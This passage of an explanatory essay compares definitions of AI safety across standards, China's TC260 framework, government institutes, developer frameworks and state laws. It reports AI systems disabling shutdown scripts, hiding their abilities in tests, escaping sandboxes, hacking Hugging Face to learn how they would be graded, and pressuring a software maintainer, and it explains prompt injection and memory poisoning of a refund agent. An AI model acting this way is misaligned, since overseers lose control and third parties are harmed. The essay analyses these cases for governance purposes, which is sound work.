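The hospital could likewise sort its reports by severity. It would then investigate all eight possible injuries and still have time for two of the complaints. But somebody would first have to read all 40 reports and decide how serious a biased sentence is compared with a wrong dose. A narrow definition avoids most of that work, but unless the hospital has another team for the 32 complaints, nobody will deal with them.

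A single score for the whole definition would make the dilution worse. If a company rated a chatbot from one to ten on each of the ten original Japanese perspectives, the chatbot could score one for high-risk use and ten for everything else, and still average 9.1. The Japanese guide doesn't tell companies to average their results, and doing so would be unwise.

Safety teams may also lack the expertise to deal with fairness, privacy and transparency. In *AI Safety: Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms*, the safety engineers Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid explain that safety management has traditionally dealt with accidental and mostly physical harm. They ask whether its practitioners can realistically take on the moral, social and economic harms of AI. An engineer who can estimate how often a brake will fail has no special training in judging whether a hiring rule is fair.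 A company can solve this by hiring people who have that training, but not just by making the safety team responsible for fairness.

An Australian survey suggests that companies find it easier to agree with broad principles than to apply them. Maddocks reports that 78% of respondents to the 2025 Responsible AI Index agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had been able to implement responsible AI practices. The survey didn't compare broad definitions with narrow ones, so the gap might be just as large under a definition limited to physical safety.

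### Whether companies can test for these qualities

The other main objection is that nobody can test a duty to be fair. Yoo and colleagues quote an ISO/IEC report on bias that declines to define fairness, calling it "complex, highly contextual and sometimes contested". According to the Australian glossary, another ISO report does define fairness, as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and is free of favouritism and unjust discrimination.

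A definition of AI safety that includes fairness is difficult to turn into a test because different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the required licence. A tool that shortlists everyone with a licence treats qualified men and women alike, but it shortlists 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. To shortlist 50 of each, it would have to reject ten men with a licence and accept ten women without one, so it would no longer treat qualified men and women alike.

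Fairness can still be tested, but the company has to choose a test and defend its choice, much as a company that follows Guide 51 has to choose a tolerable level of risk. The Japanese guide handles this better for fairness than for safety. Its safety element says only that companies should avoid damage, while its fairness element says that some bias is unavoidable and that each company should judge whether the remaining bias is acceptable, given human rights and cultural diversity.

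The guide also contains a usable fairness check, in which a tester changes a personal attribute that shouldn't matter and sees whether the result changes. A company could run 1,000 CVs through its tool twice, once with men's names and once with women's, and allow the decision to differ for no more than five of them. That limit is as definite as a limit on missed stop signs. The check would miss some bias. For example, if the tool marked down career breaks, which are more common among women, the company would need a second test to detect it.

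Privacy is easier to test in some ways. An evaluator can show the system a photograph of a stranger and ask for the person's name and address, or try to make it reveal personal details from its training data. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it doesn't want AI safety to remain "an abstract philosophy", and companies including NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft have joined its discussions about a shared evaluation environment.

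The objection is stronger for effects on society as a whole. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide now mentions job losses, declining skills and loneliness as possible effects of AI agents. The example checks in the same part of the guide cover whether users know they are dealing with an AI system and whether a person can stop it. None of them measures job losses, and it's hard to see how the developer of one agent could do so before release. A company that copied this list of effects into its safety policy would accept responsibility for effects it couldn't test for.

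Transparency is testable only if the company specifies what people should be able to find out. The Japanese element requires information "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible". A developer could say that no explanation of its model is technically possible, provide none, and still claim to comply. A company that wants to protect job applicants could instead require its staff to retrieve the CV, the model version and the ranking behind any rejection within two working days. An auditor could check this by picking 20 rejections at random and asking for these records.

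## Whether to include digital security

The Japanese definition includes security as one of its six elements, alongside fairness, privacy protection and transparency. Security is harder to classify than the others because the harm is often deliberate. Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds. If the agent misreads a complaint and pays £4,000 instead of £40, most people would call it a mistake. The company would lose about the same amount if a thief tricked the agent into paying the £4,000, but that would be an attack.

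Some definitions of AI safety exclude security threats such as theft, which a separate security team handles. Others include security in AI safety or put the two under a joint heading. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security.

### Separating accidents from attacks

The 2025 paper *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (which shares its title with Ken Huang's post) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

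A security problem in this sense involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. For the travel company, the asset is the power to pay refunds, the adversary is the thief, and the vulnerability is whatever makes the agent easy to trick. The misread complaint involves no adversary, so it is a safety problem.

The paper uses an example from communications to show why accidents and attacks need different tools. Alice can protect a message to Bob against random noise by adding a checksum, a number calculated from the message. In a simple version, she sends "140" with the checksum 5, the sum of its digits. If noise turns the message into "740", the digits add up to 11 and Bob notices the error. But a thief who changes the message to "940" can also change the checksum to 13. To detect that change, Bob needs a code that depends on a secret key.

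Intent also affects how much a test can prove. Suppose the travel company tests its agent on 10,000 ordinary emails and finds one wrong refund. If future emails are similar, the company can expect about one wrong refund in every 10,000. It learns almost nothing about thieves from this result, because thieves choose what they send. A thief who discovers the wording that fooled the agent can send it 500 times in a morning.

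### Hidden instructions

Accidents are harder to separate from attacks when an agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. The travel company's model processes both the company's rules and customers' emails as text. A thief can end an email with white text on a white background, telling the agent to pay £4,000 into a certain account. A human clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it and may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* classifies it as a security problem.

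Now suppose an honest customer forwards an old conversation in which the manager of another travel firm wrote, "Please refund this customer in full." The agent obeys that too. Nobody attacked the company, so this payment is a safety failure under the same definitions. Yet both payments happen because the agent can't reliably distinguish its employer's instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

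Sorting such cases by intent can hide how common they are. If the company has six thefts and five honest mix-ups in a year, the team handling each kind may see only a modest problem, although the agent has obeyed the wrong person 11 times. In the first hours after a wrong payment, the company may not know which team should investigate.

Some fixes work only against attacks. A filter that detects white text may stop the thief, but it won't help with the forwarded conversation. Requiring a person to approve every refund above £100 limits the damage in both cases. If the security team is responsible for the filter and the safety team for the agent's behaviour, the organisation still has to decide who is responsible for the approval rule.

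The paper acknowledges this overlap. It treats weak checks on a system's inputs as a safety flaw that attackers can exploit, and a successful prompt injection as a security breach that can cause a safety failure. A company can therefore keep both definitions if it lets staff record the same incident under each. The HSCC healthcare glossary already allows this for attacks that hurt patients.

### Putting security inside safety or beside it

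The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines safety more widely. In the January 2025 edition, as quoted in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The report defines security separately, as being "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code.

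Under these definitions, the thief's email can count against both the agent's safety and its security. If source code leaked but nobody ever misused it, the leak would count only against security. Source code is a slightly odd example, because a thief would often gain more from the model's weights, but the words "such as" mean the definition can cover weights too.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, still includes malicious use as one of its three main groups of risks, along with malfunctions and systemic risks. Its wording of the two definitions may differ from the 2025 text.

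There is a strong practical reason to include at least some attacks in safety. Under a definition limited to accidents, a delivery robot could pass its safety review even if anyone nearby could switch off its emergency stop from a phone. The robot could then run over a child because a teenager had disabled the stop as a joke. Guide 51's definition of harm has no condition about intent, so it would cover the child's injury.

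A company can define safety by the harms it covers and treat attacks as one possible cause, so that not every security problem belongs to the safety team. Under this definition, the disabled emergency stop is a safety problem, while a copied customer list is a matter for security or privacy unless the copy could lead to one of the listed harms.

A joint heading, such as the "Safety and Security" chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makes it easier to measure safety and security separately. This is useful because improving one can make the other worse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. This can make the model harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

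In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of cars meets one million pedestrians a year in ordinary conditions and another 20 who are hidden by stickers designed to fool the cars' cameras.

| | Ordinary pedestrians missed | Pedestrians with stickers missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 1 in 10,000, or 100 | 60%, or 12 | 112 |
| After adversarial training | 3 in 10,000, or 300 | 10%, or 2 | 302 |

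The security team could report that attacks now succeed only one-sixth as often, even though the cars miss 190 more people. The training would reduce the total number of people missed only if the cars met more than 400 pedestrians with stickers a year. Someone therefore has to estimate how many attackers there will be, which is much harder than counting pedestrians.

Transparency can cause a similar conflict. If the travel company publishes exactly how its agent decides on refunds, honest customers can check its decisions more easily, but thieves learn what to say to get one. Whoever decides what to publish needs to consider both groups, whatever the company calls its teams.

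### One word for both in China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security. Official English translations use "safety" in the title of China's main framework for AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and "security" in the name of the committee that publishes it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260).

English-language writing about the framework is also inconsistent in its terms. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the first version's principles as being about "AI security". Much of the framework concerns hackers, though its English title could lead readers to expect that it covers only accidents.

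TC260 prepared version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), version 3.0 was released in Jinan at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The framework classifies risks, proposes technical and organisational measures against them, and gives guidance to developers, deployers, operators and users.

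The risks fall into three groups. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. Secondary risks are wider effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and may include AI escaping human control. The official English contents page also calls secondary risks "derivative" risks, but both words translate the same Chinese term.

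The table compares some of the framework's examples with the distinction between accidents and attacks in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

| Group in the framework | Example | Accident or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models | A model invents facts | Accident |
| Inherent: models | Malicious instructions in the input get past a model's safeguards | Attack |
| Inherent: algorithms | Poor training data lead to discrimination | Accident |
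| Inherent: data | Someone tampers with the training data or an agent's memory | Attack |
| Inherent: computing equipment | A flaw or backdoor in a chip interrupts training | Either |
| Application: robots | A blocked view or a false signal makes a robot misjudge its surroundings | Either |
| Application: cyberattacks | AI helps an unskilled person carry out a complex attack | Attack |
| Secondary | AI disrupts social structures | Usually neither a single accident nor an attack |

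The framework's entry on how robots perceive their surroundings covers both sudden changes in light and deliberate interference with sensors. An advantage of using one word for both is that a company following the framework can ask one team to find out how the robot behaves whenever its sensors are wrong. The team still needs different tests for each, because an attacker can look for the angle at which the camera works worst.

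The framework is also much broader than most company policies. Its list of inherent risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, software and services. A British company that copied the whole list could have to report late processor deliveries as an AI safety issue.

Another entry describes models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. Its examples include models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and entered real systems. The last example involves an attack by the models, although nobody had attacked them. TC260 lists the models' behaviour under inherent risks and autonomous cyberattacks separately under application risks.

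TC260's framework grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. Companies and regulators are then supposed to match their safeguards to the level of risk. An agent that pays refunds to 50,000 customers without approval would presumably rank above a tool that drafts replies for ten employees.

The criteria are convenient because a company can apply them before anything has gone wrong, but they don't measure how often the system fails. Two refund agents could have the same task, abilities and number of customers, while one makes a mistake once in every 100 payments and the other once in every million. A company that grades its systems by these criteria should add a measured failure rate, and for attacks it should also record how hard the testers tried.

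**The appendix on agents.** The framework devotes nine pages of its Chinese text to an appendix titled "Agentic AI risk management framework", compared with three pages for the appendix on grading. In the main text, TC260 divides the risks from agents into four groups, which fit the travel company well:

- **Identity and permissions.** A thief steals the agent's login, or the company lets the agent make payments that its job doesn't require.
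- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands a request, or someone replaces its goal with another one.
- **Tools.** A booking service that the agent uses sends it false information.
- **Memory.** A thief plants a note that a certain customer is always entitled to a full refund, and the agent acts on it three weeks later.

The planning group covers design limits, changes in the agent's surroundings and malicious interference, so it would include both the thief's hidden sentence and the honest customer's forwarded email. For agents, this is more practical than separating cases by intent.

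The appendix follows a policy on agents that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the policy as the first time China systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance instead of another application of language models.

**Changes since 2024.** TC260 has published a new version every September.

| Version | Main groups of risks | What changed |
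|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent and application | First classification of risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent, application and derivative | Five risk levels, and a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (2026) | Inherent, application and secondary | Separate sections on agents and robots, and the appendix on agents |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version introduced grading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also lists the misuse of weapons knowledge, the abuse of open-source models and effects on jobs among that version's additions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three types of risk in version 1.0, whereas China Media Project counts two. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng also describes two in a state television interview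 included in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Loss of control had come up before 2025. China Media Project found that version 1.0 considered the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing this a governing principle, which a researcher quoted by China Daily called a "major leap". Wen attributes version 3.0's emphasis to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. An agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

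A longer copy of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), also mentions stronger rules for supply chains and a list of what people must not do when downloading and using open-source models.

The framework isn't a binding law. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies, so a company operating in China has good reason to compare its own practice with it. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes an expert who describes three layers of evaluation: the company's own assessment, a third-party check, and spot checks by regulators.

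The same report quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, who says there is still a need for regular professional tests that check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and measure the strength of safeguards. The first two are mainly security concerns, but a test of safeguards could cover ordinary use as well as attacks.

Chinese authorities are also building a benchmark for AI models. It addresses both leaked data and invented facts, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Buyers should ask suppliers for separate results on the two.

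Companies that work in both Chinese and English can avoid most of the confusion by using more specific terms. Chinese engineers call functional safety *gongneng anquan* and cybersecurity *wangluo anquan*. A bilingual contract that promises only *anquan* could cover injuries, stolen data or both, so the parties should list the harms and causes they mean.

### Why the UK and US institutes changed their names

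The UK and US governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The new names suggest a narrower scope, but the institutes' work hasn't always matched them.

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

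Peter Kyle said at the time that the institute's work would not change. His claim is hard to reconcile with the part about bias, because the institute's original plans included bias. But he was largely right about accidents. In July 2025, the institute announced a £15 million alignment research programme, most of which would count as safety under the definitions in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

The UK AI Security Institute's name does little to settle whether an incident is a matter of security or safety, because one incident can be both. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's own analysis, describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. This involved security because the maintainer was attacked, and safety because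 the attack was an unintended result of the institute's test.

In the United States, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a move away from using national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and other security problems in foreign AI systems.

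The American institute was working on security before the word "safety" was removed from its name. In January 2025, it published tests of how easily hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both cases, so its apparent security depended on how much effort the testers put into attacking it. A low success rate for attacks therefore means little without a description of the attacks.

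In September 2025, the renamed centre used similar tests to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models it tested. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

In January 2026, the centre asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. The request covered hidden instructions and also untampered models that pursue the wrong objectives. The American centre therefore now includes some accidents under "security", much as some definitions of safety include attacks. An organisation that wants to follow either government's approach should copy a dated description of its scope instead of relying on the institute's name.

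### The dispute over who judges a system safe

In 2026, the disagreement about terms became a dispute about authority. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes two communities that disagree about how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

Much of the dispute concerns incidents involving AI agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation would grade them. In other cases, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software.

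Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment. On this view, the main problem is that the agents were willing to break into another company's systems, and better barriers will not be enough if agents become more capable and learn to conceal their reasoning. Judging a system safe therefore requires understanding what it tends to do when it meets an obstacle.

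Many security specialists see a failure of containment instead. In *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, Sancho (2026) argues that the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had no malicious intent and were pursuing their assigned goals. He recommends the methods that security teams already use for people and software, such as giving each user only the access the job requires, separating networks, and layering defences. Anyone judging whether a system is safe would then need to know what it can reach and how quickly someone can stop it.

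The two incidents he discusses support different sides. Anthropic's models reached outside systems because someone had configured the test environment incorrectly, and they used fairly ordinary methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. A competent network engineer might have prevented this without knowing anything about alignment. OpenAI's model reportedly found and used a previously unknown vulnerability. An engineer couldn't have fixed it beforehand, although another layer of defence might still have stopped the model.

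Sancho also writes that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to its task. That is very close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. He is right that the model didn't need to be malicious, but the safety researchers' concern can be justified without malice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an organisation needs evidence from both safety researchers and security engineers. Suppose a company's agents carry out two million tasks a year and try to cross a boundary in one of every 1,000, which makes 2,000 attempts. If containment stops 99% of them, 20 succeed. Safety researchers can reduce the number of attempts, and security engineers can reduce the share that succeed.

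Multiplying the two rates works only if the 99% applies to the agents that make the attempts. If the company measured containment with weak agents, but most attempts come from its most capable ones, the barriers might stop only half, and 1,000 attempts would succeed. Neither group can detect this error from its own figures, so they need to test the barriers against the agents most likely to attack them.

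Some security specialists also object that policymakers don't consult them. Lee (2026) complains in *Secure What Is Already Here* that nobody from cybersecurity or incident response took part when Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI in September 2026. He also doubts that people really believe the more extreme predictions, since hardly anyone is cashing out their retirement savings. This argument is weak, because someone who thinks a disaster is 10% likely still has reason to save for retirement. His complaint about the briefing is more convincing, since people who investigate break-ins know things about the 2026 incidents that alignment researchers may not.

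Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), by Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI, proposes using cybersecurity methods to enforce limits that matter to AI safety. Organisations would define red lines, test whether systems cross them, and prove that they comply. The travel company could, for example, forbid its agent to use any login an employee hasn't given it. Security engineers could check the logs, and safety researchers could give the agent tasks it can't finish without breaking the rule.

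Such a test would give both groups the same evidence, but it wouldn't settle who chooses the red lines or how many failures are acceptable. Neither security engineers nor alignment researchers have special authority to decide how much money customers may lose. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on society's values, so the person who approves the agent should be able to explain that decision to customers as well as to both groups.

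## Whether to include misuse, catastrophic harm and loss of control

Suppose a school buys a chemistry tutor that runs on a general-purpose AI model. The tutor tells a pupil to pour water into concentrated acid instead of the other way round, and hot acid splashes her hand. The burn counts as harm under Guide 51, but probably not under the model developer's safety framework, because frontier developers' frameworks deal mainly with disasters, such as an attack with a chemical weapon that the model helped somebody make.

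Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm, while "catastrophic" describes how bad the harm is. The frameworks combine cause and severity, so they count misuse only if it could be catastrophic. An organisation that writes its own definition doesn't have to combine them. If the tutor keeps emailing parents after a teacher has told it to stop, the school has lost control of it. The school's safety policy could cover this even if the emails are harmless.

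### What the frontier frameworks cover

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how these frameworks work. A developer sets capability thresholds in advance, beyond which a model would be too dangerous to release, or even to develop further, without extra protection. It tests its models against these thresholds, and if a model reaches one, the developer has to add safeguards or stop. Capability is a proxy for risk, since a test can measure how well a model answers questions about poisons but not how many people will ask them in order to poison someone.

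OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must then have safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too.

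OpenAI includes self-improvement, although faster research doesn't itself injure anybody, because progress could become too fast for it to oversee, and people might then lose control of the system. One sign of the Critical level is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost without frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion would exclude slow damage that people can still repair, such as AI tutors gradually making a generation worse at chemistry.

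A capability can fail the measurability criterion because the tests are poor, even if it is very dangerous. OpenAI puts nuclear threats and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, among "research categories" that it studies but doesn't yet track. A buyer shouldn't assume a risk is low just because it isn't on the tracked list.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different scope from the *Preparedness Framework* and a much lower threshold. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If we read "hundreds of billions" in the *Preparedness Framework* as at least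 $200 billion, that document's financial threshold is at least 200 times as high. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of equipment would therefore reach the financial threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a contract that refers to "OpenAI's definition of safety" is too vague.

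Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, figures similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic now publishes risk reports under the policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and new biological and chemical weapons.

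Google DeepMind and Meta have similar frameworks. The table includes their 2025 versions, which they may since have replaced.

| Framework | Main risks | Severity at which a risk counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
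| Anthropic, *Risk Report* (2026) | Misalignment, automated AI research, new biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Severe harm, with no figure |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic harm, with no figure |

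Developers deal with smaller harms outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI states that its other safety measures address many risks below the "severe" level, and that it set that threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention. Its incident response plan also covers a wider range of safety incidents. Anthropic has a separate usage policy that forbids fraud and harassment, among other things. But the school can't assume that a model that passed the tests in a safety framework was also tested for bad laboratory advice.

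Pistillo sorts criticisms of these frameworks into three groups: the frameworks are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. On vagueness, reasonable people could disagree about when help with a weapon becomes "meaningful". The safeguards can be vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's High standard requires.

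The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. It clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April, and the August risk report lists another update to that threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and puts its notes on the old "AI Safety Levels" in an appendix. A customer relying on the original promise should check how much of it remains.

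### The EU code and systemic risk

The EU's AI Act calls the dangers of the most capable models "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

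The tutor's bad advice about acid would probably not qualify, even if 10,000 schools used the tutor, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths. It is broader than Guide 51's list of harms because it mentions fundamental rights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that developers of models with systemic risk must always assess:

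- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort people's behaviour, for example in an election.

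METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, built an example framework for an imaginary developer around these four risks. The developer also has to look for any other systemic risks that its model's capabilities create. An earlier version, based mainly on the third draft of the code, carries a warning that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance.

The code's list probably explains why OpenAI's two frameworks differ on manipulation. The 2023 version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion as a risk, but the 2025 version doesn't. OpenAI's newer framework, which also serves as its public summary for the EU code, covers harmful manipulation but has no detailed risk tiers for it. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, since a persuasive paragraph looks the same in an honest campaign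 and a dishonest one, but it means the public may be using the model before anyone has good evidence about this risk.

### The thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

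The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The law's definition is therefore limited by cause as well as by harm. Suppose a model that controls trains misreads a signal and 60 passengers die. The model hasn't helped with a weapon, evaded control or done anything resembling murder, so the accident probably falls outside the definition despite the number of deaths. Guide 51's definition would certainly include it.

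OpenAI's summary of the threshold also differs slightly from the law. It mentions more than 50 "fatalities", while California also counts serious injuries. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would reach the legal threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition may still cover the attack, because it introduces the figure with "including", but a compliance team should use the wording of the law.

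New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments largely replaced that text with California's wording, so a summary that gives the 100-person threshold is probably based on the old bill.

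A high reporting threshold can exclude incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

Reserving the heaviest duties for the worst risks makes sense, but a similar threshold makes less sense for reporting, because people learn how to prevent disasters largely from near misses. If one escape in 500 (an invented figure) led to a catastrophe, a regulator that heard only about catastrophes would learn nothing until about the 500th escape, on average. An organisation that borrows California's definition should set a much lower threshold for its own incident log.

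California officials still have choices to make about how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The 2026 calls for common standards

OpenAI and Microsoft both called for common standards in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States that would depend on a model's capabilities. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international standards under American leadership.

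Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that OpenAI's standards could cover. Companies would measure how much of their AI research the AI does itself. They would agree on which automated research needs immediate human review. They would also classify and report incidents by common severity levels. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

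The part about incidents could help with the gap in California. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI official as saying that the standards should cover incidents both in tests and in the real world. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a test, so the standards would cover their escape.

On 13 October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective safety standards", as reported in Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). Microsoft gave more detail in December in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This goes further than OpenAI's international standards. The document also suggests legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and stronger checks on who is using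 AI.

The headings in the two companies' papers cover measurement, testing, misuse, human control and incidents, but none indicates a definition of safety. Smith's phrase doesn't settle the definition either. Microsoft asks governments for "safety and robustness standards", which suggests that it sees robustness as separate from safety, whereas the Japanese guide treats robustness as partly a matter of safety.

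Standards can be useful without a shared definition of AI safety. Two countries could agree on how to test a model's hacking skills even if only one of them regards biased hiring as a safety problem. Incident reports are harder to standardise without a shared definition, because a common severity scale doesn't help if the countries disagree about which events count as safety incidents.

### The objection from safety engineering

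Some critics think frontier developers misuse the word "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing what they require.

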